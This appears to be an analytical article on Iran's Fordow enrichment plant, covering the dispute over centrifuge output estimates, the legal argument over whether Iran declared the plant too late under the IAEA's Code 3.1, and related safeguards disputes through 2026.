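The two research groups disagreed over the figure of 0.44. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article on the Fordow Enrichment*, thought that even 0.6 to 0.7 was "undoubtedly too low". They argued that many of the centrifuges listed as enriching were broken or idle, so dividing the plant's output by all of them understated what each working machine produced. They expected new machines at Fordow to do better, at 1.0 to 1.5 SWU. In a second critique, *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article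 on Fordow*, Albright and Brannan (2009) calculated that 0.44 implied yearly production at Natanz of 532 to 704 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, when the plant was making almost 1,000 kg.

Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, replied that their critics had used Iran's logbooks, which overstated production. Between November 2008 and October 2009, Iran estimated its output at 924 kg, but independently calibrated scales recorded 814 kg. They saw no reason to think Iran ran fewer machines when inspectors were away. They also argued that Natanz was the best guide to Fordow, because Iran had struggled with the IR-1 for years and was likely to improve it only gradually.

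They had the better data for 2009, but their forecast soon proved wrong. The calibrated scales recorded about 71 kg a month over the period they had studied, but about 110 kg a month, from fewer centrifuges, between late November 2009 and the beginning of May 2010. Albright and Walrond put average output in early 2010 at about 0.9 SWU per machine, twice the Federation's figure. Some of the increase may have come from the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges and may have left the better ones running. By the summer of 2011, the year Iran had planned to open Fordow, average output had fallen to 0.74 SWU. None of Albright and Walrond's averages for 2007 to 2011 reached the 1.0 to 1.5 SWU that Albright and Brannan expected of new machines.

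On these figures, the American claim about reactor fuel was right by a wide margin. Even at 1.5 SWU per machine, Fordow would have needed 26 years to enrich enough uranium to run one large reactor for a year.

The claim about bombs depends on the starting material, which the officials did not specify. Making one 16 kg bomb a year from natural uranium would have required about 1.1 SWU per machine, slightly more than Natanz ever averaged in those years, and making two would have required about 2.1. From low-enriched uranium, Fordow could have produced enough for one bomb a year at 0.44 SWU per machine and enough for two at 0.9. The output in the archive, 30 kg a year from low-enriched uranium, works out at about 0.5 SWU per machine. If that figure is genuine, Iran's planners expected the centrifuges to perform nearly as poorly as Barzashka and Oelrich described and still considered the plant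 large enough.

The larger bomb would have needed about 990 kg of low-enriched uranium. By the end of October 2009, Natanz had produced uranium hexafluoride containing roughly 1,190 kg, but all of it was under IAEA seals and cameras. Inspectors would probably have noticed the loss long before Iran had enough material for a bomb, so Albright and Brannan supposed in 2009 that the American officials meant natural uranium. But the IAEA also monitored the plant at Esfahan that made natural uranium hexafluoride, so Iran would have needed a secret conversion plant as well, as Barzashka and Oelrich pointed out.

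They argued that if Iran expected to be caught taking uranium from Natanz, it would do better to expel the inspectors and enrich the uranium at Natanz, which had more centrifuges. Albright and Brannan replied that bombers could probably destroy Natanz, while a plant deep in a mountain might survive. Their reply is strong because a country whose centrifuges can survive an attack has less need to finish quickly.

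Barzashka and Oelrich thought Fordow made the most sense as one of several similar plants, and they saw Iran's November 2009 announcement of ten more plants as support for this view. In October, Iran had told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared nuclear facilities under construction or in operation. When the IAEA asked whether it had decided to build any, Iran replied only that it would report "the existence of any other nuclear facility" in accordance with the Safeguards Agreement.

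They also considered Fordow too small to serve as the backup that Iran described. It was small compared with the plan for 54,000 centrifuges at Natanz, but only 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz were enriching uranium on 2 November 2009. With 3,000 of the same type, Fordow could have replaced about three-quarters of that output. In Nuclear Engineering International, Barzashka and Oelrich added that a backup might be meant to discourage an attack on Natanz by making it pointless. Other countries threatened Natanz because of its potential to make bomb material, so a backup meant to deter them would need the same potential, even if Iran never intended to build a bomb.

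## Whether Iran declared Fordow too late

The inspections did not establish when Iran decided to build Fordow, but much of the legal argument does not depend on that date. Iran's letter of 21 September 2009 was early under the 1976 text of Code 3.1, whenever Iran made the decision, and late under the modified text, even on the dates Iran gave. The main disagreement is about which text bound Iran in 2007, and the American law professor Daniel Joyner has argued that neither did.

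### Iran's case

An unnamed political source in Iran argued on 2 October 2009, in the statement that Iran Watch republished, that the declaration was not late. The source said the 1976 text lets a state finish building an enrichment plant and install every centrifuge before telling the IAEA, as long as it gives notice six months before uranium goes in. Iran had given notice almost 18 months ahead, when the plant still needed 1.5 to 2 years of work. The source concluded that Iran could lawfully have waited longer and had declared the plant early to build confidence.

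Iran's mission in Vienna stated the country's official position in a note of 9 June 2010, published in Spanish translation in the IAEA's *Comunicación de fecha 10 de junio de 2010* (2010). Iran wrote that it had applied the modified text voluntarily since 2003 and had stopped because of the Security Council's resolutions, which it considered illegal. It argued that the IAEA had no legal basis for complaining about late design information because Iran was now applying the 1976 text. It said it had done more at Fordow than that text required by submitting a questionnaire, opening the whole plant, holding meetings, and letting inspectors take swipe samples and reference photographs, and that this met its duties under Articles 8, 42, 43 and 44 of the Safeguards Agreement.

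In the same note, Iran refused to discuss when it had designed the plant or what its original purpose was. It quoted Article 43, which lists the contents of design information, and argued that the IAEA's questions went beyond the list. The list includes a facility's purpose, so the IAEA was entitled to ask what Fordow was for. But Iran was right that the list does not include the date of the decision to build. That date is irrelevant under the 1976 text, but the IAEA needs it to tell whether a state reported on time under the modified text, and Article 43 gives the agency no clear right to it.

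Iran's argument is serious. The only deadline in the treaty itself, in Article 42, depends on when nuclear material arrives. The 1976 text expressed that deadline in days, and the IAEA long accepted that much notice as sufficient. When Iran sent its letter, Fordow had no uranium or centrifuges. Iran planned to open the plant in 2011, so it gave about three times as much notice as the 1976 text required.

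### The deadlines under each rule

The table applies the three provisions to the two disputed start dates. Several governments told the IAEA that design work began in 2006, while Iran said it received the site and started building in the second half of 2007. Nobody has documented when Iran decided to build the plant, so the table uses each start date as the decision date. It also assumes that the first uranium was due at the plant on 21 March 2011, 18 months after Iran's letter.

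| Rule | If Iran decided in 2006 | If Iran decided in the second half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 42 | No fixed day, but before March 2011; the letter came 18 months before that limit | The same |
| Original Code 3.1 | Due 22 September 2010; the letter was a year early | The same |
| Modified Code 3.1 | Due on the day of the decision in 2006; the letter was about 33 to 45 months late | Due on the day of the decision in 2007; the letter was about 21 to 27 months late |

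Under the 1976 text, the letter would have been late only if Iran had planned to bring uranium into the plant before 20 March 2010. Inspectors still found no centrifuges there that May, so whether the letter was late hardly depends on Iran's exact schedule.

Besides a first notice, the IAEA's standard wording of the modified text requires a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts. If Iran accepted that wording in 2003 and began building in the second half of 2007, as it said, the deadline for the questionnaire fell between early January and early July 2007. Iran announced its return to the 1976 text in March, during that period. The timing is consistent with a government trying to avoid reporting construction it was about to start, but it is equally consistent with retaliation for the new sanctions.

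A decision in 2006 would matter because Iran was then still applying the modified text. Notice would have been overdue before Iran changed its position, and the change could not cancel a deadline Iran had already missed. Acton wrote that if the United States was right about an early start, Iran "obviously breached its obligations". This is a good argument against Iran's claim that it suspended the modified text in 2007, but not against the claim in the 2010 note that Iran had only ever applied that text voluntarily. If Iran's acceptance in 2003 created no obligation, Iran owed no notice in 2006 either.

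An even earlier decision would have a mixed effect on Iran's position. Satellite images show work at the site from 2002. Ford (2009), in *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, pointed out that if Iran already meant the site for enrichment then, it could not have been responding to threats against Natanz, which was not publicly known until August of that year. But a decision in 2002 would have fallen under the 1976 text. Iran's duty to report would have begun on 26 February 2003, when it accepted the modified text, which also required information on projects as they developed. On that basis, its letter was about six and a half years late.

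### Going back to the 1976 text

The IAEA bases its answer on Article 39 of the Safeguards Agreement, which allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only if Iran and the agency both agree. The agency never agreed to Iran's return to the 1976 text.

In *The Qom Enrichment Facility*, a March 2010 commentary, Joyner agreed that the IAEA's position was "generally in harmony" with Articles 54 to 58 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under those articles, one party to a bilateral treaty normally cannot end or suspend it alone unless the treaty allows it. Joyner's defense of Iran therefore depends on showing that the Subsidiary Arrangements are not a treaty.

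The 1969 convention covers treaties between states, so it does not strictly apply to an agreement with the IAEA, which is an international organization. A second Vienna convention, adopted in 1986, covers treaties between states and international organizations, but it had not entered into force at the time of the dispute. The mistake does little harm to Joyner's argument. The 1986 convention repeats the relevant articles almost word for word under the same numbers, and lawyers generally regard the main rules in both as customary law, which applies whether or not a convention is in force.

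Customary law offers Iran one possible way around Article 39, because it lets a party suspend a bilateral treaty if the other party commits a material breach. In 2007 Iran accused the IAEA of repeatedly leaking confidential information, and in the 2010 note it called the leaks a grave violation of Article 5 of the Safeguards Agreement, which requires the IAEA to protect such information. To suspend the rule on this ground, Iran would have had to show that the leaks came from the IAEA and were serious enough to defeat an essential purpose of the agreement. It would also normally have had to notify the IAEA of its claim and allow time for an objection, but it told the IAEA only after suspending the rule.

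In 2010 Iran also gave a different main reason, the Security Council's resolutions. Even if those resolutions were illegal, they were acts of the Council, not breaches by the IAEA of its agreement with Iran. Iran's complaint about leaks was the better legal argument, but Iran did not develop it. The IAEA's reading of Article 39 stands unless the arrangements never had legal force.

### Parliament and the change of 2003

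In its 2007 letter, Iran also argued that its parliament, the Majlis, had never ratified the modified text. Acton called this "absurd" because Iran had not asked parliament to ratify the original Subsidiary Arrangements either. He added that Iran regularly agreed to changes in the arrangements without a vote. For example, as the enrichment plant at Natanz grew, Iran reluctantly accepted improved safeguards there, which also required amendments.

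Iran's unnamed source contradicted Acton on the first point, claiming that the National Consultative Assembly, Iran's parliament before the 1979 revolution, had ratified the 1976 provisions. If true, this would strengthen Iran's case, because Iran could argue that changing a text parliament had approved also required parliament's approval. But the source cited no law or date of a vote, and may have confused the arrangements with the Safeguards Agreement, which parliament did ratify. Iran did not repeat the claim when it discussed Code 3.1 in its 2010 note.

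A vote in 1976 would not settle the matter, because the Safeguards Agreement, which parliament had approved, lets the government and the IAEA change the arrangements without going back to parliament. Acton's second point does not depend on what happened in 1976 either. If every amendment needed ratification, Iran would have had to treat its later agreements about Natanz as invalid too, and it did not.

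International law also makes it hard for a state to escape a commitment by citing its own constitution. Under Article 46 of both Vienna conventions, the state must show that its consent broke a fundamental rule of its internal law and that the breach was obvious to the other side. Here the IAEA had a letter from the Iranian government and a treaty that allowed changes by agreement. A state can also lose the objection by continuing to act as if it were bound. Iran applied the modified text for four years and declared the heavy water reactor at Arak under it before raising the question of ratification.

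### The legal force of Subsidiary Arrangements

Joyner went further than Iran, arguing that neither version of the Subsidiary Arrangements was ever legally binding and that Iran therefore did not need a right to change them. Whether an international agreement is a treaty depends on what the parties intended, and he looked for their intention in the text of the Safeguards Agreement.

Joyner began with the word "arrangement". International lawyers seldom use it for a binding treaty, and more often use it for political understandings, such as the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security in Europe. He admitted that the name does not settle whether an arrangement is binding.

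Joyner relied more on the difference between how the Safeguards Agreement and its Subsidiary Arrangements take effect. The agreement took effect only after Iran notified the IAEA that it had met its constitutional requirements, and amendments must go through the same steps. The agreement requires no such notification for the Subsidiary Arrangements. Article 77 of Iran's constitution requires parliament to approve international treaties and agreements. Joyner reasoned that if Iran's negotiators had meant the arrangements to be binding, they would have made the text require parliament's approval. Since the text did not require it, he took the arrangements to be guidelines that officials could adjust.

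Joyner's constitutional argument relies on Article 77 of the Islamic Republic's constitution, which Iran adopted in 1979. Iran signed the Safeguards Agreement in 1973, so the negotiators cannot have had that article in mind. They may have been thinking of a similar rule in Iran's 1906 constitution, which also required parliament to approve treaties, but Joyner did not make that case.

The difference in procedure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Joyner cited Articles 11 to 17 of the Vienna Convention as the test of whether an agreement is binding, but those articles list ratification as only one of several ways for a state to consent to a treaty. Under Article 13, two parties can also bind themselves by exchanging documents, if they intend the exchange to have that effect. Governments routinely do this for technical agreements. One would expect a procedure without ratification for a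 non-binding understanding, but equally for a binding agreement that the parties expected to revise often.

Andreas Persbo, an international lawyer who then headed VERTIC, a London group that works on treaty verification, replied within weeks. In *Acton vs Joyner* (Persbo 2010), he acknowledged that the Safeguards Agreement does not expressly give the arrangements legal force. But it refers to them so often that he regarded them as "part and parcel" of the agreement, which he thought would not be meaningful without them. He also noted that the arrangements enter into force under Article 40, as a contract does, and argued that an international organization can make contracts with states and is entitled to expect them to be kept. Persbo was less certain about the outcome than Acton. He concluded that it was "debatable" whether Iran had kept its agreement, but did not explain why.

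Ford made the fullest reply in 2012. He argued that the arrangements do not need their own ratification because they take their force from the Safeguards Agreement. When Iran ratified that agreement, it approved a method for settling the details and undertook to follow the results. To show that the details were meant to be binding, Ford listed the matters the agreement leaves to the Subsidiary Arrangements:

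- the system of accounting for nuclear material and the records the operator must keep;
- the time limits for design information;
- what the state must do if it loses material;
- the IAEA's right to install seals and surveillance equipment;
- the points in a plant that inspectors may visit, and how often.

If these were only guidelines, a government could decide for itself how often inspectors came, and Ford doubted that any party to such an agreement had intended that. He also pointed to Article 60, which requires Iran to send its reports in one of several specified languages unless the Subsidiary Arrangements provide otherwise. A non-binding guideline could hardly override that treaty obligation.

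Ford warned that the whole safeguards system would fall apart if the arrangements were optional. That is a reason to want them to be binding, but it does not prove that Iran agreed to be bound by them. He also wrote that no state had treated them as optional before 2007, which is weak evidence because few governments would have had occasion to say they were. But he was right that Iran's position was inconsistent. Iran treated the 1976 text as binding but not the modified one, although it had adopted both in the same way. Joyner avoided the inconsistency by denying that either text was binding, a view that Iran did not adopt.

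The best evidence against Joyner's view is in Article 42, the only provision he thought applied. He quoted its requirement to supply design information "as early as possible" before material arrives, but the article also leaves the time limits for new facilities to the Subsidiary Arrangements. Since Code 3.1 sets the deadline that Article 42 calls for, it is difficult to treat the article as a legal duty and the deadline as advice. Ford did not persuade Joyner, who again denied that the arrangements were binding in a debate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Joyner 2012).

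The IAEA's view falls between the two. In March 2009 its Legal Adviser treated the modified text as an obligation but doubted that following the old timetable in itself breached the Safeguards Agreement. This is hard to reconcile with Ford's theory. If the time limits bind Iran because Article 42 calls for them, missing them should also breach the agreement. The Legal Adviser apparently regarded the arrangements as separate obligations, less weighty than the agreement, but he did not explain what made them binding.

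### The unpublished letters

Joyner acknowledged that outsiders probably could not settle the question, because Iran and the IAEA had not made public the Subsidiary Arrangements or the letters of 1976, 2003 and 2007 about them. The letter of 26 February 2003 matters most. If Iran wrote that it accepted the modified text, the exchange looks like an agreement under Article 39. If it wrote that it would apply the text voluntarily, or until parliament had voted, Iran's later arguments would be much stronger.

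The published evidence suggests that Iran accepted the modified Code 3.1 in 2003. The IAEA reported that June that Iran had accepted the change, and Iran is not known to have objected to that description at the time. In its March 2007 letter announcing that it was suspending the modified text, Iran itself wrote that it had "accepted" the text in 2003. It described its earlier conduct as voluntary only later. If the 2003 letter had contained a reservation, Iran would have had good reason to quote it when defending its position on Code 3.1 in 2010, but it quoted none.

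In the 2010 note, Iran treated the modified text like the Additional Protocol, which it had also applied for a time and then dropped. It cited a statement by the Non-Aligned Movement that distinguishes legal obligations from voluntary confidence-building steps. The comparison weakens Iran's case because the protocol needed ratification to enter into force, while the modified text needed only an agreement with the IAEA.

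The argument over Article 39 does not depend on these letters, because the article is public and nobody claims that the IAEA agreed to the change. Acton's reply about ratification depends on them only slightly. Both the claim that Iran never bound itself in 2003 and any confident rejection of that claim depend on them almost entirely.

### Article 42 on its own

Even if Joyner was right about the arrangements, Iran still had to satisfy Article 42. He thought it plainly had, because no nuclear material had entered Fordow by September 2009. But the article requires information "as early as possible" before nuclear material arrives, so sending it at any time before then is not enough. By Iran's account, it had the site and was building the plant in 2007. It could have given the IAEA the plant's location, purpose and planned size then, nearly two years before it did.

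Iran's best reply is to point to the IAEA's past practice. The agency had long told other states that six months' notice was enough, so it could not easily tell Iran that 18 months was too short.

By 2009, however, every other state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive agreement was applying the modified text, as the IAEA noted that November. If state practice helps to interpret "as early as possible", the more recent practice favors earlier notice. But those states were reporting earlier because they had changed their Subsidiary Arrangements, not because they had come to read Article 42 differently. The Legal Adviser gave more weight to the older practice, and on that view Article 42 alone does not show that Iran declared Fordow too late.

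But he was not considering a hidden plant. A state that conceals a plant for two years can hardly say that it supplied the information as early as possible. This would be the strongest argument that Iran breached the Safeguards Agreement itself, but the IAEA did not make it when it reported on Fordow.

### The Security Council's orders

Apart from any duty to give notice, Iran was obliged to suspend enrichment. In July 2006, in resolution 1696, the Security Council called on Iran to suspend all enrichment-related work. Ford considered that resolution a provisional measure and not yet a binding order, while Joyner wrote that it "ordered" Iran to stop. They did not disagree about the result, because in December 2006 the Council made suspension mandatory in resolution 1737, adopted under Article 41 of the UN Charter. The Council reaffirmed the order in March 2007 and March 2008.

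Building a new enrichment plant is enrichment-related work, which the Security Council had ordered Iran to suspend. Reporting Fordow on the day Iran decided to build it would have satisfied the modified Code 3.1 but would not have made the plant lawful. By Iran's own dates, all construction of the enrichment plant took place while the order was in force. If Iran decided to build in 2006, it may have done so before the order became binding, but it still had to stop work that December. Joyner, who found no clear violation in the timing of Iran's letter, agreed that Iran was violating the Council's resolutions.

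Iran answered that the resolutions were illegal. In its 2010 note, it wrote that there was no legal justification for stopping peaceful work it had a right to do under the NPT and the IAEA's Statute. It added that it had voluntarily suspended enrichment for more than two and a half years. But UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives those obligations priority over other treaties. A right to enrich under the NPT would therefore not have excused Iran from the order. Iran could argue that the Council had exceeded its powers, though the Charter gives a state no simple way to test that claim.

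The modified Code 3.1 required Iran to report a decision that the Security Council had forbidden it to carry out. A government determined to go ahead would have been reporting its own violation while the Council could still press it to stop or add to the sanctions. This does not excuse Iran's silence, but it is one reason Iran had more to lose from early notice after 2006 than in 2003.

### The decisions of 2009 and 2010

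In paragraph 17 of its report of 16 November 2009, the IAEA concluded that Iran had reported Fordow too late, which was "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements". It held that the modified text still bound Iran, so the report was late even if Iran had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, as it said. The IAEA therefore did not have to prove an earlier date from satellite images and foreign intelligence. It reached the same conclusion about the Darkhovin power plant.

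The IAEA found that Iran had failed to meet the Subsidiary Arrangements, but did not claim that Iran had breached the Safeguards Agreement. This wording stayed within the limits the Legal Adviser had set.

Ford thought this was a bureaucrat's way of calling it a violation. Four days after the report, he argued that the Board now had no choice, because under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute it "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council. He read the article as leaving inspectors to determine non-compliance as a technical matter, whether or not the Board had made a finding. The Legal Adviser took the opposite view, that the Board decides how serious a violation is. Ford predicted that the Board would not report Fordow to the Council.

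The Board reported the late notice on 27 November 2009 but did not call it a breach. *Letter dated 7 December 2009 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2009) contains the text. In one clause of the preamble, the Board noted "with serious concern" that Iran had built the plant "in breach of its obligation to suspend all enrichment related activities", which the Security Council had imposed. In the same clause, it used the IAEA's milder phrase for the late notice, calling it "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations under Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements.

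In the operative part, the Board urged Iran to stop construction at once, apply the modified Code 3.1, and explain the plant's purpose and history. It also called on Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared facility, and asked the Director General to send the resolution to the Security Council.

The vote was 25 to 3. Venezuela, Malaysia and Cuba voted against, and six states abstained, according to DW's *Iran rebuked* (2009). The Los Angeles Times' *IAEA board votes to censure Iran* counted seven abstentions or absences, so one of the 35 members presumably did not vote. Russia and China supported the resolution, which Germany had drafted.

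Commentators disagreed at first about whether the Board had found Iran in non-compliance over Fordow. Joshua Pollack argued in Arms Control Wonk's *The Vienna-New York Two-Step* (2009) that it had done so in substance, noting that the Board had sent Iran's case to the Council in February 2006 without using the term, and sanctions had followed. He withdrew the argument after Mark Fitzpatrick, a former American diplomat, explained that in 2006 the Board was forwarding a finding it had already made. On 24 September 2005 the Board had formally found that Iran's earlier failures "constitute non compliance in the context of Article XII.C" of the Statute, but it made no such finding about Fordow.

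Fitzpatrick thought it should have. He supposed the drafters left the word out to win more votes and preserve a small chance of a deal on fuel for the Tehran research reactor. Earlier that month, Peter Crail had also called for a clear ruling, in the Arms Control Association's *Report Confirms Iran Did Not Meet Safeguards Obligations at Qom*. He wanted the Board to set a precedent against states reinterpreting their safeguards obligations on their own. The Board set only a limited precedent. A large majority rejected Iran's reading of Code 3.1, but the Board did not decide whether a state that hides a plant until shortly before start-up violates its safeguards agreement.

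The UN Security Council went further on 9 June 2010, the date of Iran's note to the IAEA. In *Resolution 1929 (2010)* (2010), it decided that Iran "shall without delay comply fully and without qualification" with its Safeguards Agreement, "including through the application of modified Code 3.1". According to Crail, the Council also noted that a state cannot unilaterally suspend such provisions. Twelve members voted in favor, Brazil and Turkey voted against, and Lebanon abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010) reported that these three countries argued for more time for a fuel agreement that Brazil and Turkey had just reached with Iran.

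The word "including" makes applying the modified text part of complying with the Safeguards Agreement. That is closer to Ford's theory than to the Legal Adviser's. Ford considered the order legally unnecessary, but noted that it would have obliged Iran to apply the modified text even if Iran had been right about everything else. After the order, Iran could rely on the arguments about parliament or the status of the arrangements only if it also rejected the Council's authority, which it did.

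The resolution could not change what Iran had been required to do in September 2009. The Council either confirmed an obligation that Iran already had under the modified text or created a new one nine months after Iran's letter. The Board also used firmer language later, calling the modified text "a legal obligation for Iran" in June 2024 (IAEA, 2025).

No court or tribunal has ruled on the question. Article 22 of the Safeguards Agreement allows Iran or the IAEA to take a dispute about its interpretation to arbitration, but there is no public record that either asked for it. Arbitrators could have decided whether the letter of February 2003 bound Iran. In arbitration, Iran would have risked losing an argument it could otherwise keep making. The IAEA already had its Board's support, and an unfavorable ruling could have weakened the Subsidiary Arrangements of every other state.

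## Later disputes under the same rule, from late 2009 to 2026

In its resolution of 27 November 2009, the Board asked Iran to confirm that it had not decided to build any other undeclared nuclear facility. Two days later Iran's government announced that it would build ten more enrichment plants.

### The ten plants

The cabinet told the atomic energy organization to start work on five plants at sites it had already chosen and to find sites for the other five. The IAEA asked for details. The modified Code 3.1 required Iran to provide them immediately, because the cabinet's order was a decision to build. The 1976 text, which Iran was applying, required nothing until 180 days before uranium was due to arrive at the first plant. Iran gave the IAEA no substantive answer. In August 2010 Salehi said that Iran had finished surveying the sites and would begin building one plant around March 2011.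 The IAEA asked about that too, without success.

Iran may have had little to declare, because it had installed only a fraction of the centrifuges planned for Natanz and was nowhere near able to fill ten more plants. The timing suggests that the announcement was mainly a reply to the Board. In November 2013 Iran promised the IAEA it would clarify the announcement, and in an interim agreement with six powers that month it agreed not to open any new enrichment sites. It did not declare another enrichment plant until June 2025.

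The episode exposed a weakness in the modified text. A state's duty to report begins when it decides to build, and the IAEA cannot easily tell a real decision from a boast. Iran could have ended the questions by admitting that it had not decided anything, but that would have meant retracting what it had told its own public.

### The 2015 nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, accepting limits on its nuclear program in exchange for sanctions relief. Many of these limits were due to expire after a set number of years. Iran also agreed to notify the IAEA that it would fully implement the modified Code 3.1, and this commitment was to last as long as its Safeguards Agreement remained in force.

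The clause restored the practice but did not settle the legal argument. In the IAEA's view, Iran was resuming an obligation it had had since 2003. But the deal described both sides' measures as voluntary, which was consistent with Iran's claim that it had only ever applied the modified text by choice. Iran also stated in the deal that it would treat new sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out its commitments.

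When the deal took effect in January 2016, the Security Council's earlier resolutions on Iran lapsed, including the 2010 order to apply the modified text. If Iran later abandoned the deal, the IAEA would again have to rely on the disputed Subsidiary Arrangements.

Fordow remained open but stopped enriching. Iran agreed to keep uranium out of the plant for 15 years and to turn it into a center for nuclear physics and technology. It could keep 1,044 of its roughly 2,700 centrifuges there, in six cascades. Two cascades were to make stable isotopes, which are not radioactive and are used in medicine and industry, and the other four were to stay idle. For the same 15 years Iran was to enrich uranium only at Natanz, so a new enrichment plant anywhere else would have broken the deal even if Iran had declared it on time.

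While the deal was in force, Iran used the modified text at least once to report a decision early, as the rule intends. In early 2018 it told the IAEA that it had decided to develop nuclear propulsion for ships. When the agency asked for design information, Iran answered that the project would involve no facility for its first five years, so there was nothing yet to inspect.

### The halt of February 2021

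The United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law requiring the government to end the deal's additional monitoring unless the sanctions were lifted. Iran stopped implementing the modified Code 3.1 on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's February 2026 report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol the same month.

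Iran treated both the protocol and the modified Code 3.1 as voluntary measures under the deal. That was accurate for the protocol, which Iran had never ratified. It is harder to defend for the modified Code 3.1, because Iran had promised to apply it for as long as the Safeguards Agreement was in force, and that agreement still is. Iran's best answer is that it made the promise as part of a bargain the United States then abandoned. This might release Iran from the deal, but the IAEA was not a party to it and traces the obligation to Iran's 2003 letter.

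The IAEA replied, as it had in 2007, that Iran could not change or suspend the rule on its own. It has repeated this many times, including in February 2024. The EU has also told the Board that the modified Code 3.1 "cannot unilaterally be suspended". As in 2009, Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in operation that does not apply the modified code.

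The IAEA's description of the violation has become stronger, however. In 2009 it called the late notice of Fordow inconsistent only with the Subsidiary Arrangements. In its reports of February and June 2026, it wrote that Iran's failure to implement the modified text was "contrary to its NPT Safeguards Agreement". That is close to the position Ford took in 2012, but the IAEA does not explain the change in those reports, so it may reflect looser drafting more than a new legal opinion.

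Another dispute over advance notice arose in early 2023, after Iran changed how it produced highly enriched uranium at Fordow without telling the IAEA first. The agency called this "inconsistent with Iran's obligations under its Safeguards Agreement", in a report to member states quoted by Crisis Group, a research organization that studies armed conflict. The head of Iran's atomic energy organization called the report "incorrect". The duty to report design changes at an existing plant comes from the Safeguards Agreement, so this complaint did not depend on which version of Code 3.1 applied. The IAEA responded by inspecting Fordow more often, which it could do only because it already had regular access.

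### Darkhovin and other announced reactors

Iran publicly announced its plans for new reactors, so the IAEA did not need intelligence to learn of them. In June 2023 Iran's atomic energy organization reported on its website that the country had chosen locations for new power reactors and a research reactor. In November Mohammad Eslami, the vice president who heads the organization, said that excavation for the main building of the IR-360, the 360-megawatt reactor planned for Darkhovin, would begin "in the coming days". Iran had withheld information about this reactor between 2007 and 2009.

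In February 2024, the IAEA reported Eslami's statement to the Board and noted an announcement on his organization's website that work on the "Iran Hormoz" nuclear power plants had started "by order of the president". A presidential order to build is a clear example of the authorization that starts the duty to report under the modified text, whereas the 1976 text still allowed Iran to wait for years before reporting.

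The IAEA says Iran's position has prevented the agency from receiving early design information on any of the new reactors Iran has announced. The agency nevertheless lists Darkhovin, under the name Karun, among the 22 facilities that Iran has declared. In February 2026 the facility was in the early stages of construction and contained no nuclear material. As in the earlier dispute, Iran probably withheld information to keep its legal position consistent.

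### The tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain

The site that most resembles Fordow before its exposure is a tunnel complex just south of Natanz, inside Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, or Pickaxe Mountain. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. By April 2023, satellite images showed four tunnel entrances, two on each side of the mountain, each about 6 meters wide and 8 meters high, according to UNB's *Iran's nuclear program*, which drew on analysis by the Associated Press and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

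Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General since 2019, has repeatedly asked Iran what the tunnels are for. In April 2025, after new images had shown another deep tunnel and a new security perimeter, he told reporters in Washington, "They are telling us, it's none of your business" (Al-Monitor, 2025). Grossi said it "cannot be excluded" that Iran would store undeclared material there, but he did not want to speculate about its intentions. He called Iran's view that it need not inform the agency in advance "unique in the world".

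Iran's legal duty depends on what the site is for. A workshop that makes or assembles centrifuges handles no uranium, so neither version of Code 3.1 requires a state to report it. The Additional Protocol covers such workshops, but Iran stopped applying it in 2021. If Iran has described the site truthfully, it therefore has no obligation under Code 3.1 to answer Grossi. If it has instead decided to put an enrichment plant in the tunnels, it is already in breach of the modified text but not of the 1976 text, and its reading of the rule allows it to conceal the plant until it is nearly ready.

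The public evidence does not show which is the case. *Iran Continues Work at Key Nuclear Site, Violating U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, reports that Western intelligence agencies suspect an undeclared enrichment plant, but cites no specific evidence of one. It adds that the tunnels are deeper than Fordow's and that IAEA inspectors have never visited them. The depth does not prove that the site is an enrichment plant, since Iran also had good reason to protect a centrifuge workshop after the 2020 explosion.

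Work at the mountain has sped up since the bombing of Iran's other sites. Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. CNN reported that the United States is developing ways to strike the complex, according to Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026).

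In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security pointed out another buried site, near Behjatabad, halfway between Pickaxe Mountain and Isfahan. Cook (2026) reported in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* that visible work had begun in December 2025 and that the site's purpose was unclear. Sam Lair, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told her that the tunnel entrances looked like those of Iranian missile bases but that it was too early to be sure. American analysts had also had difficulty determining the purpose of the tunnels at Qom.

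### The enrichment plant at Isfahan

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its Safeguards Agreement. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites, not its refusal to apply the modified Code 3.1. The same day, Iran notified the IAEA of a new plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Eslami said publicly that the site was already built, was in a secure place, and would start enriching once the centrifuges were installed.

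If that was true, the notice was late under the modified text, because Iran must have decided to build the plant well before finishing it. The notice could have been on time under the 1976 text if Iran did not plan to bring in uranium before about 9 December. Iran had made the same defense over Fordow, but Isfahan was apparently further along when declared than Fordow, which by Iran's account had still needed at least 18 months of work.

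The IAEA asked for immediate access to examine the design information and check it against the plant, and Iran agreed. Inspectors planned to go on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors from the country. The IAEA had intended to examine the design information at the site, so it did not get to see that information either.

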